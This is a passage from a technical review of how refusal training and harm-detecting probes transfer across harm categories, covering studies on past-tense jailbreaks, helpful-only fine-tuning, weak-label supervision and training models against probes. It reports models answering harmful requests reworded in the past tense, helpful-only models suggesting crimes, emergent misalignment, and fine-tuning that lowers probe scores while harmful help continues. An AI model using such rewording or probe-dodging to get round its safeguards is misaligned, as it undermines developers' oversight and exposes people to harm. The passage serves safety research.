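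The ranking of the constitutions also changed with the training data. Under broad training, virtue ethics was the safest, with harmful answers 4.4% of the time, followed by deontology at 6.3% and consequentialism at 7.8%. Del Pinal and colleagues treat deontology and consequentialism as tied. Under harassment-only training, consequentialism was the safest at 18.5%, followed by virtue ethics at 22.0% and deontology at 22.8%. The subordinate constitution was last in both cases. On misinformation, the other three did about equally well under broad training, but the consequentialist model fell behind after training only on illegal acts.

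The researchers argue from this that developers should test how well a set of principles carries over to new situations, as well as how safe it makes a model on familiar ones. That seems sensible, but the changes in ranking are less certain than they look. The significance tests treat the five answers to each request as independent, although answers to the same request are likely to be similar. With 240 requests, a gap of 3.5 points could be due to chance. Each version also came from a single training run, and another run might have put the top three in a different order.

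### A model trained without privacy examples

Zong and colleagues had already reported complete transfer to an unseen category in models that take both images and text. Their dataset, VLGuard, covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. They trained LLaVA on 500 images with their safety examples, leaving out everything related to privacy, together with 5,000 ordinary examples. The resulting model answered none of the privacy test questions about harmful images. The original LLaVA had answered 72.6% of the questions about harmful images across all categories.

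The result is encouraging, but a score of zero cannot show whether privacy examples would provide a smaller benefit. In addition, GPT-4 wrote the questions for all the categories from the same instructions, so they may share phrasing that the model could learn to associate with refusal.

A more basic problem is that fine-tuning on VLGuard may have partly restored behaviour that LLaVA had learned before, possibly including refusals about privacy. LLaVA's text component came from Vicuna, a chat model that already refused most harmful requests, and Zong and colleagues had shown that training on images weakened those refusals. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, whereas the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA built on it failed to refuse 26.5%. Del Pinal and colleagues' starting model had no safety training to recover, so their test avoids this problem.

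Zong and colleagues also compared VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset. Training on the text dataset cut the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench's written requests from 6.5% to zero. When harmful instructions came with a harmless image, the rate hardly changed, from 87.5% to 85.1%. When the image was harmful, the rate fell from 72.6% to 56.6%. In this experiment, moving from text to images was a bigger obstacle to transfer than moving to a new harm category, although the categories in the two datasets may not have matched.

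### Familiar harms in the past tense

A change much smaller than adding an image can also defeat refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests, from ten categories that companies train their models to refuse, and reworded them as questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 57% of the past-tense versions, with one attempt each.

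With 20 attempts per request, the rate for GPT-4o reached 88%. Across eight models, it ranged from 27% for Llama-3 8B to 98% for R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks. These figures count a request as answered if any attempt succeeded, so the single-attempt figure is the fairer comparison with direct requests. Under a stricter judge model, GPT-4o's rate after 20 attempts was 65%.

Rewording requests in the future tense had less effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 53% of the past-tense requests but only 5% of the future-tense ones, so rewording alone doesn't explain why the model failed to refuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat historical questions as more innocent, or that refusal training contains more hypothetical and future-oriented requests.

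Refusals also held up better for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for malware and fraud. The researchers think this is because requests in the first three categories contain more telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that probes use alarming words as a shortcut, so a high refusal rate on direct requests in a category doesn't show that the model has learned what makes them harmful.

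Adding past-tense examples to the training data largely fixed the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of 50 past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
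| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The refusals carried over to requests that weren't in the training data, but the researchers split the requests at random, so the training and test requests came from the same ten categories. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse a new form of request, though it becomes less helpful. It doesn't test whether a model that learned to refuse the form in fraud requests, for example, would also refuse it in cybercrime requests.

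Refusals carry over to a new language, as other researchers have found, but not to a new tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this is because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but must represent past and present differently. They did not measure these representations.

They later ran the same test on o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that reason before they answer. The success rates after 20 attempts were 84% and 78%, respectively, although the answers were often less specific and less useful to someone with bad intentions. In the successful cases, the model typically acknowledged in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, then answered anyway because the question was historical. A separate filter that OpenAI used to block harmful requests to o1 stopped 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. These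 models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

### Training models to comply

Some researchers need models that never refuse, for example to measure how much an AI could help with a cyberattack. They make these helpful-only models by training an ordinary assistant to comply with harmful requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) studies the side effects of this training, which is the opposite of safety fine-tuning. Its results give a rough idea of whether such training also spreads unevenly across harm categories.

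In some respects, the effects of the training spread well beyond the training data. The researchers trained one of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. All the training was in English, but the Qwen models also complied with harmful requests in Chinese. They refused fewer questions about subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, even when the training data included no such questions. Models trained on the same amount of harmless data instead still refused most harmful requests, so the change came from the examples of compliance.

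Other behaviour changed less. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. When users asked about a harmful answer it had given, it often expressed regret, as did Jinx, a helpful-only version of a Qwen model. Jinx still sometimes refused questions about Chinese politics, and the answers it did give often strongly favoured the Party. The training had evidently made Jinx more willing to answer without changing what it had learned to say on the subject.

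The training also affected behaviour unrelated to refusal. Jinx sometimes suggested crimes to users who had asked innocent questions, while the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more rarely, mostly by wishing for fewer restrictions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Further training on harmless data from humans raised misalignment, in some cases to as much as three times its original level.

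These experiments examine how far a change in refusals spreads to other behaviour. Because the harmful training examples were not limited to one kind of harm, the experiments don't test transfer to a held-out category. The models seem to learn several partly separate things. The researchers got more consistent results by training the models on a written description of a helpful-only character, including questions and answers about it. But they had to specify individual behaviours, such as obeying a developer's instruction to refuse harmful requests, because the models didn't pick these up from the general description.

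An experiment with base models, which have had no assistant training, is more relevant to Del Pinal and colleagues' results. Researchers used only maths problems to train several of these models to follow instructions. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, although nothing in the maths problems taught them to. A tendency to refuse can therefore be present after the initial training on text. If Mistral-7B had a similar tendency and the helpful-only training mostly suppressed it, 500 examples about harassment might have been enough to bring it back. That would fit the persona account, and the narrow training would not have needed to teach the model about chemical harm.

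Harmful training may also leave a model's ability to recognise harm largely intact. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three code-writing models answered 97% to 98% of a set of harmful HarmBench requests after such training, yet linear probes on their later layers still identified harmful requests with an AUROC above 0.97. The researchers fitted a new probe to each model and tested it by cross-validation, so the result doesn't show that recognition extends to unseen categories. It does make it plausible that fine-tuning mostly changes whether a model refuses requests it recognises as harmful. A narrow safety fine-tune could then improve refusals well beyond the categories it trains on, because it would only have to reconnect refusal to a recognition of harm that already covers many categories.

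## Experiments with weak or self-generated harm labels

What imperfect labels cost a safeguard depends largely on whether their mistakes are scattered at random or concentrated in one kind of harm.

### Random mistakes and a missed category

When half the prompts are harmful, flipping a random fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the length of a difference-in-means direction by $1-2e$ without changing where it points. AUROC doesn't depend on that length, so with unlimited data, labels with 20% random errors would give the same AUROC as perfect labels. With limited data, label errors shrink the gap between the two group averages but leave the sampling noise in those averages about the same, so a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples to compensate. That is 2.8 times as many at $e = 0.2$ and 25 times as many at $e = 0.4$.

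Random labelling errors shrink the direction more when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the labeller flips 20% of the labels. The group labelled harmful then contains 80 harmful prompts and 180 harmless ones, and the direction shrinks to 28% of the length it would have with correct labels, compared with 60% if half the prompts were harmful.

Systematic mistakes are a different matter. Take the toy model with $a = b = 1$, and suppose that the training data contain equal numbers of harmful A, harmless A, harmful B and harmless B prompts. The labeller gets everything right except that it marks all the harmful B prompts harmless. If we put the average harmless prompt at zero, the group labelled harmful has the mean $v_A$. The group labelled harmless has three equal parts, one of which is really harmful B, so its mean is $v_B/3$. The probe's direction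 is therefore

$$w = v_A - \tfrac{1}{3}v_B.$$

Here $v_A \cdot v_B = 1$ and each category direction has a squared length of 2, which gives

$$w \cdot v_B = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad |w|^2 = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{9} = \tfrac{14}{9}.$$

The cosine between $w$ and $v_B$ is

$$\frac{1/3}{\sqrt{14/9}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.19.$$

Multiplying category B's own z-score of 2.05 by this cosine gives 0.39, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65. If the training data had contained nothing from category B, the direction would have been $v_A$, the cosine 1/2 and the AUROC 0.85. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe detects 4% of category B's harmful examples when the category is mislabelled in training, and 19% when it is absent.

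The same calculation works for a third category, C, that is missing from the training data.

| Training data | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A and B, both labelled correctly | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| A labelled correctly, harmful B labelled harmless | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The mislabelled category also reduces transfer to C, because subtracting $v_B/3$ removes part of the shared direction $g$ along with B's residual. Performance on A hardly changes, so a developer who checked the probe only on A would miss the problem.

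The damage is worse when categories have less in common. In the earlier transfer matrix, the shared direction accounts for 23% of each category direction's squared length. With that little overlap, the AUROC on B falls from 0.68 to 0.41, so the probe would rank harmful B prompts below harmless ones more often than not.

Few labellers miss a category completely. If the labeller misses a fraction $m$ of the harmful B prompts and makes no other mistakes, then

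$$w \propto v_A + \left[(1-m) - \frac{m(2-m)}{2+m}\right] v_B.$$

The bracket is zero when $m = 2/3$. So in this set-up, the B examples improve detection of B as long as the labeller catches more than a third of the harmful ones, however large the shared part is. Below that, leaving the category out would work better. A missed category would probably harm a logistic regression more than a difference in means, because training the regression directly pushes down the scores of the mislabelled prompts.

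### Students and supervisors

Burns and colleagues tested whether a model trained on such labels copies their mistakes, using base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On a task closer to safety training, predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

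The students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Longer training made this worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

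More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Recovery also improved with an added training term that rewarded a student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the widest gap between models, this term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

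None of this settles what happens when a supervisor misses a whole harm category. Burns and colleagues warn that a student can learn a supervisor's systematic errors if they are easy to learn, and in their preliminary experiments students generalized better when the errors were hard to imitate. A supervisor's error of treating all requests about self-harm as safe is probably one of the easier ones to copy, because it follows a short rule about a recognisable topic. The confidence term might help if the student initially considers such requests harmful, but it could equally reinforce the mistake if the student shares it.

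The early experiments on harm used much smaller models. In the pilot study where Ye and colleagues recovered 18% of the gap on safety, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium. The unsafe prompts came from AdvBench and S-Eval, while ChatGPT wrote the safe ones. Prompts from such different sources are usually easy to separate, so it is surprising that even correct labels gave a score of only 0.863. In the example Ye and colleagues describe, both models recognised the safe prompt and missed the unsafe one.

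The pilot also measured toxicity, meaning how offensive a model's continuations of given sentences were. The average score was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the strong model trained on the original data. Ye and colleagues report that the student recovered 0.373 of the gap between the weak and strong models. By their own formula, it recovered 0.037 out of 0.059, or 0.63, and 0.373 is the fraction that remained. Recovery therefore looks considerably better for toxicity than for safety, though the toxicity gap was small.

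Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied harmlessness further in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred as more harmless, and the models had to pick the preferred one. They split the data at random into three sets of 4,000 pairs, one each for training on correct labels, training on weak labels and testing. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia, an open series. The Pythia models had 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

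Students were more accurate when their supervisors were more accurate, but they lost accuracy with longer training. GPT-2-XL, the largest of its series, eventually fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached 92.45% when trained on correct labels. Since such a small model can do this, the preferred answers probably differ from the rejected ones in some obvious way, perhaps in style, so the test is weak evidence about subtle judgements of harm.

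Their theory is more useful for thinking about missed categories. In a regression version of the problem, they prove that

$$d(F^\star, F_{sw}) \le d(F^\star, F_w) - d(F_{sw}, F_w),$$

where $F^\star$ is the correct function, $F_w$ the weak supervisor, $F_{sw}$ the student trained on its labels, and $d$ a measure of how far apart two functions' outputs are. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount on which the two disagree. The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct function, and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also one of them.

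A student improves on its supervisor to the extent that it cannot reproduce the supervisor's errors. Category residuals can make those errors reproducible. If a model has a direction for self-harm, a linear probe can copy a supervisor's blind spot for self-harm by putting a negative weight on that direction. The probe then agrees with its supervisor, so no gain is guaranteed. A probe with enough data can't copy random errors, because they correspond to no direction in the activations. The guarantee is also an average over all the data, so a student could improve overall while keeping the blind spot.

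The usual measure, the share of the performance gap recovered, could easily hide a student's failure to learn one category. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time on nine harm categories and 50% of the time on a tenth, for an average of 77%. Its student reaches 90% on the nine and stays at 50% on the tenth, for an average of 86%. If correct labels would give 95% on every category, the student has recovered half of the gap even though it has learned nothing about the tenth category.

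### Labels from the model itself

A developer can also try to extract a judgement the model has already formed, without using an outside labeller. Contrast-consistent search asks a question about each example and appends "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. It then searches the model's activations for a direction that gives the two copies confident, opposite scores. Another method, easy-to-hard generalization, trains a probe on easy questions with known answers and applies it to hard ones.

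In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether unsupervised elicitation methods answer the question asked. One of their datasets contains news-site comments labeled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each comment had one of these features while another was also present in the data.

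The methods mostly identified toxicity correctly. When the task was to identify sexual explicitness, their predictions matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels. The only exception was a prompting method in which the model labels examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels included in the prompt. Similarly, when the task was to identify factually correct political statements, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

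Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salience, or how strongly a feature stands out in the model's activations. Their experiments with maths problems fit that explanation. Adding a character who agrees with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while adding punctuation lowered it by under 5 points and changing the tense by under 2.

For harm categories, this suggests that a label-free method might find whichever kind of harm stands out most and miss the others. A direction found in a mixture of abusive comments and calm requests for dangerous chemistry could easily be a direction for abusive language. Toxicity and sexual explicitness are both common entries in harm taxonomies, so the news-comment result is also some evidence that models represent them separately. If they shared a single direction, it would not matter much which of the two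 a method found.

Another of their datasets has sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was an easy-to-hard probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

A probe trained on numbers is very unlikely to have learned what malicious code looks like. It presumably learned to detect whether the model represents a statement as true, and the question about the commands came from the prompt. This method can be applied to unseen categories without harm labels or a shared harm direction. It requires a model that can already answer the question, which may be why the larger model did so much better.

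Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe (which end counts as "true"), keeping whichever sign gave the better AUROC. This slightly inflates the methods' scores. They also tested only prompting and probes, not fine-tuning on weak labels, so salience may be less of a problem for the students in the previous experiments.

Martin and Roger fine-tuned a classifier on its own guesses. Their models classify much better when they reason first, and the one-token training described earlier improved these reasoned judgements about as much as a modest attempt at reinforcement learning did. They used both facts in a training loop. The model reasons about each example in an unlabelled dataset and assigns a label. The researchers then train it to produce those labels in one token, without reasoning. The improved model reasons about the dataset again to produce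 new labels.

Performance rose in each of five rounds and approached that of a model trained on correct labels. This is probably the best evidence so far that self-generated labels can work for monitoring. The method likely works because the model labels more accurately when it reasons than when it answers quickly, so it can learn from its own labels in each round. The loop should also average out mistakes that vary from one piece of reasoning to the next, much as random flips average out in the toy model.

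Self-training has no obvious way to correct mistakes that the model makes every time. If a model's reasoning leads it to label every example of some unfamiliar fraud "harmless", five rounds of training will only make it more confident in that label. Burns and colleagues tested a related idea, in which a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one still. This helped on chess puzzles but made little difference on language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences.

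### How many labels a probe needs

Random labeling mistakes matter less when labels are plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured how quickly probes improve as labels are added, using 20 base models and between 32 and 1 million labels.

On several public safety sets, a simple probe was already close to its best score with 32 labels, because the words alone often reveal the label. This makes Llorente-Saguer's high AUROC from only 100 AdvBench requests look less remarkable. Wu and Wei therefore first had to build harder datasets, using pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. One harmful request asks which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless partner asks the same about stage money.

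Wu and Wei define the error as 1 minus the AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe trained on $D$ labels, they fit

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

$E(N)$ is the error the probe approaches as the number of labels grows without limit. It falls as the model grows, by about 14% for each doubling in size in the main example. The fraction on the right is the share of the gap between chance error and $E(N)$ that remains. It starts at 1 and shrinks as labels are added, faster for larger models.

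In the main example, a probe reads every layer and every token of Qwen2.5 models to tell true statements from false ones. We can calculate the expected AUROC from the fitted values $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$.

| Labels | AUROC, 7 billion parameters | AUROC, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
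| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula's predictions differ from the measured errors by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. The same form fits the other five tasks, which include general harm, jailbreaks and violations of written policies. Each task needs its own constants, though, so the numbers above don't apply directly to harm detection.

A simple probe on the last token approaches its best performance with fewer labels than the larger probe needs, but the larger probe does better when there are many labels. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the two performed equally well at about 9,100 labels. For a new harm category with a few hundred examples, the simple probe would usually be the better choice.

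Wu and Wei didn't vary label quality. They suspect that noisy labels explain why the fit was loosest for policy violations, where the labels combine human votes, listed categories and language model judgments. If the rule for random flips applied to their probes, 10,000 labels with 20% of them flipped would be as useful as about 3,600 correct ones. The expected AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter model would then fall from 0.86 to about 0.80, and adding more labels would make up the difference.

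More labels won't fix a systematic mistake, because each new batch contains it. The laws also don't describe unseen categories, since the test examples came from the same kind of data as the training examples. In the toy model, a probe trained only on other categories levels off at lower performance than a probe trained on the category itself, so it has a higher error floor in Wu and Wei's terms.

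### Training a model against a harm probe

A harm probe can be the weak supervisor for a safety fine-tune. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with the probe as the only signal about harm. The researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed.

They first trained probes on the activations of 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. These labels were already crude, since every token in a harmful answer counted as harmful, including words like "the". In each training step, the language model wrote answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and the probe gave each token in them a score $z$, with positive scores meaning harmful. The training then adjusted the language model's weights to reduce the loss

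$$\max(0,\; 1 + z),$$

which is zero once the score is at or below −1. A second term penalised changes in the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

When the probe stayed fixed, this loss fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, a measure of how much harmful help an answer gives, stayed above 0.40.

A linear probe computes a score $z = w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount in the direction $-w$, every score drops, and a large enough shift brings all of them below −1. Harmful and harmless answers stay as far apart as before, but they are now on the same side of the unchanged boundary. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which describes a very similar experiment, reports this kind of shift, with the harmful feature still encoded in the activations.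 This is the threshold problem from the toy model, except that training causes the shift instead of a change of topic.

To fix this, the researchers ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the language model after each change to it and adjusted the probe to the new activations. A uniform shift in activations then doesn't lower the loss, because the probe's boundary moves too. The language model can reliably lower the loss only by writing answers whose activations resemble those of harmless answers.

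With updated probes, harmful answers became much less common, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following. However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, the retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many responses were garbled, especially Mistral's.

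A probe detects what is wrong with an answer but doesn't specify a good one, which explains the odd replies. The tests of ordinary ability include no harmless prompts that sound harmful, like those in XSTest, so we don't know whether someone asking how to kill a Python process would also get a recipe.

New probes fitted to the retrained models detected harm with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. So a supervisor with an AUROC well below 1 changed behaviour substantially without destroying the information that a monitor relies on.

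The test prompts came from different collections than the training data, so the results show some transfer between sources. But the main scores average over topics, so they can't show whether the improvement reached harms the probe wasn't trained on. Updating the probe wouldn't help with a missing category, because each update uses the same labelled answers.

### Weak labels and unseen categories together

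No published experiment seems to train on weak labels from some harm categories and test on others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* comes fairly close because it held out whole risk topics, but it used the same safe-or-unsafe labels with and without those topics, so it didn't compare good labels with bad ones. The weak-to-strong experiments did compare them, but they split their data at random, so every kind of harm could appear in both training and test.

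We can only draw inferences by combining the two kinds of study. If a weak supervisor's mistakes are close to random, extra labels should largely make up for them, and transfer should look much as it does with good labels. Real supervisors' mistakes are probably more systematic. The guard models in Kang and colleagues' tests did far better on hate speech than on identity misrepresentation, so labels from such models would be fairly good for some categories and very poor for others. Low recall is the particular danger, because harmful prompts that the supervisor misses end up among the harmless examples.

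The toy model suggests an easy precaution. A developer who knows that a labeller is unreliable on some topic can remove all prompts on that topic before training.

An experiment to check this could use the 11 CatQA categories, with matched harmless prompts for each. Researchers would train the same probe or classifier on correct labels, on a weak model's labels, and on correct labels randomly flipped to match the weak model's overall error rate. They would then score each category separately, including several held out of training. If training on the weak model's labels worked as well on the held-out categories as training on the randomly flipped labels, that would suggest the weak model's mistakes don't line up with directions for particular harms. If it worked much worse, the researchers could drop the categories the weak model handles badly and see whether transfer recovers.

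## Measured angles and dimensions of harm directions

Researchers can look for a shared harm direction without a transfer test by computing one direction per category and measuring how similar the directions are. This method requires no cut-off or held-out category, but the result depends heavily on the harmless prompts used as a baseline.

### Cosines and effective rank

The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between two category directions,

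$$\cos\theta_{AB} = \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{|v_A|\,|v_B|}.$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, with either sign. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, that is 0.016. A measured cosine of 0.1 is therefore well above chance, but too small to help much with transfer.

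Sampling noise usually lowers a measured cosine. Each direction comes from a limited number of prompts, and the errors in two independent estimates are nearly at right angles to each other. Researchers can gauge the noise by estimating one category's direction twice, from separate prompts, and taking the cosine $r$ between the two estimates. The measured cosine between two categories is then roughly

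$$\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}\;\cos\theta_{AB}.$$

If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are both 0.5, two categories with identical true directions will show a cosine of only 0.5.

With dozens of categories, effective rank condenses all the pairwise angles into one number. Shah and colleagues stacked their 55 probe vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Each $\sigma_k^2$ is the part of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $k$-th of a set of perpendicular axes, starting with the axis that captures the most. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes, $K$, that together capture a chosen share $\tau$ of the total, known as the energy:

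$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\big).$$

To interpret this number, suppose that 55 directions have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $\rho$. Then $\sigma_1^2 = 1 + 54\rho$, and each of the other 54 squared singular values is $1 - \rho$.

| Cosine between every pair | Energy along the first axis | Effective rank at 95% energy |
|---|---|---|
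| 0.3 | 31% | 52 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 42 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 28 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 1 |

The toy model with equal shared and category-specific parts has a cosine of 0.5 between categories, so its effective rank is 50 even though every category contains the shared direction. So a high effective rank doesn't rule out a useful shared direction. An effective rank of 1 means the directions are almost identical.

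### Fifty-five nearly parallel probes

Shah and colleagues found that their probes had an effective rank of 1 at 95% energy in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B except the second-to-last. Judging by the table, a typical pair of probes has a cosine of about 0.95, although longer vectors count for more in the calculation. On Qwen2-7B the probes also lay mostly along one axis, at lower energy levels.

If probes for erotic text and ransomware are nearly the same vector, each should work almost perfectly on the other's subcategory. Shah and colleagues ran a harder test. They combined the 55 probes into one detector that used the highest probe score, then ran it on 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.90 on held-out data from the probes' own subcategories and 0.5 for guessing. The errors were mostly harmful requests that the detector classified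 as safe, especially in the earliest and latest layers, even though using the highest of 55 scores makes it easier to flag a prompt.

The choice of harmless examples could explain both the near-perfect agreement and the poor result on HarmBench. All 55 probes apparently used the same ten Alpaca prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts would affect every direction.

Sampling error alone can make the directions for unrelated categories look substantially alike when the same ten harmless prompts are subtracted from each. Suppose each "harmful" group were really a random set of ten ordinary prompts. Each difference-in-means direction would then be $e_c - e_0$, where $e_c$ is the error in the average of group $c$ and $e_0$ is the error in the average of the shared harmless group. These errors have about the same length and are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two directions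 is about $|e_0|^2$, each direction's squared length is about $2|e_0|^2$, and the cosine is about 1/2.

For two directions to have a cosine of 0.95, the part they share must have 19 times the squared length of the part specific to each. Sampling error can't produce a shared part that large, so the CatQA questions and the Alpaca prompts must differ systematically. The difference may be harm, or it may be that CatQA consists of questions written to a single plan, whereas Alpaca consists mostly of instructions.

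Some of the words the probes respond to suggest that harm isn't the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues ran their probes over 300 passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text for testing toxicity, and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several subcategories. The lists for weapons and data theft, which came from different layers, shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". These look more like words from news reports than signs of either harm.

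Clusters of the probe vectors also matched CatQA's 11 categories only about as well as chance, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.0003 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Ransomware and spyware probes ought to be closer to each other than to tax planning probes, but ten prompts per subcategory may be too few to show it.

Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and they conclude that each subcategory may have a more complex structure than a single direction. The new probes' directions were also similar to one another, with at least 84% of their energy along one axis in every layer. So the harmful questions differ from the Alpaca prompts along at least two directions common to the subcategories, as expected if the two sources differ in many ways.

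The new probes' accuracy is weaker evidence about how many directions represent harm. A probe's weight vector rarely points in the same direction as the difference between the two group averages, so removing it can leave much of that difference in place. Twenty short prompts also contain only a few hundred tokens, and a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can nearly always separate that many training points, whatever their labels.

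### Angles in an untrained model

A model that has barely started training is a useful control. Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model, through 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training). They used 1,000 prompts from each of seven harm categories in the BeaverTails dataset and subtracted one fixed set of Alpaca prompts. Their report is exploratory and calls for some caution, since the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against writing by language models.

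At the first checkpoint, the category directions already had AUROCs of about 0.9, and the broad pattern of angles between categories was visible. Both results probably come from vocabulary, because an untrained model's activations carry little information beyond which tokens are in the text. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, the AUROCs at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

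The angles changed most in the first 100,000 training steps and were fairly stable afterwards, so the final pattern is not simply left over from the start of training. But a cosine of 0.7 between two categories is hard to interpret without the cosine in the untrained model. Neither Shah and colleagues' effective rank nor any of the other angles below has an untrained-model baseline.

### Harm recognition and refusal

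Harm categories could also look alike because chat models refuse requests from all of them. Zhao and colleagues separated the harm signal from the refusal signal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template that follows it.

Removing the template tokens after the request lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 96% to 59% for Llama 3, from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2.

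They then collected prompts on which harm and refusal come apart. Some were harmful requests that the model had answered. Others were harmless requests that it had refused, such as a question about how to strangle options, which is a trading strategy. For each activation $h$, they calculated

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

which is positive if the activation is closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, harmful requests scored high even if the model went on to answer them, and harmless requests scored low even if it refused them. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the scores followed the model's decision. The harm direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had an average cosine of only about 0.1 on Llama 2.

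A further experiment used steering, in which researchers add a direction to the model's activations to see how the output changes. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harm direction therefore affected the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction affected its tendency to say no.

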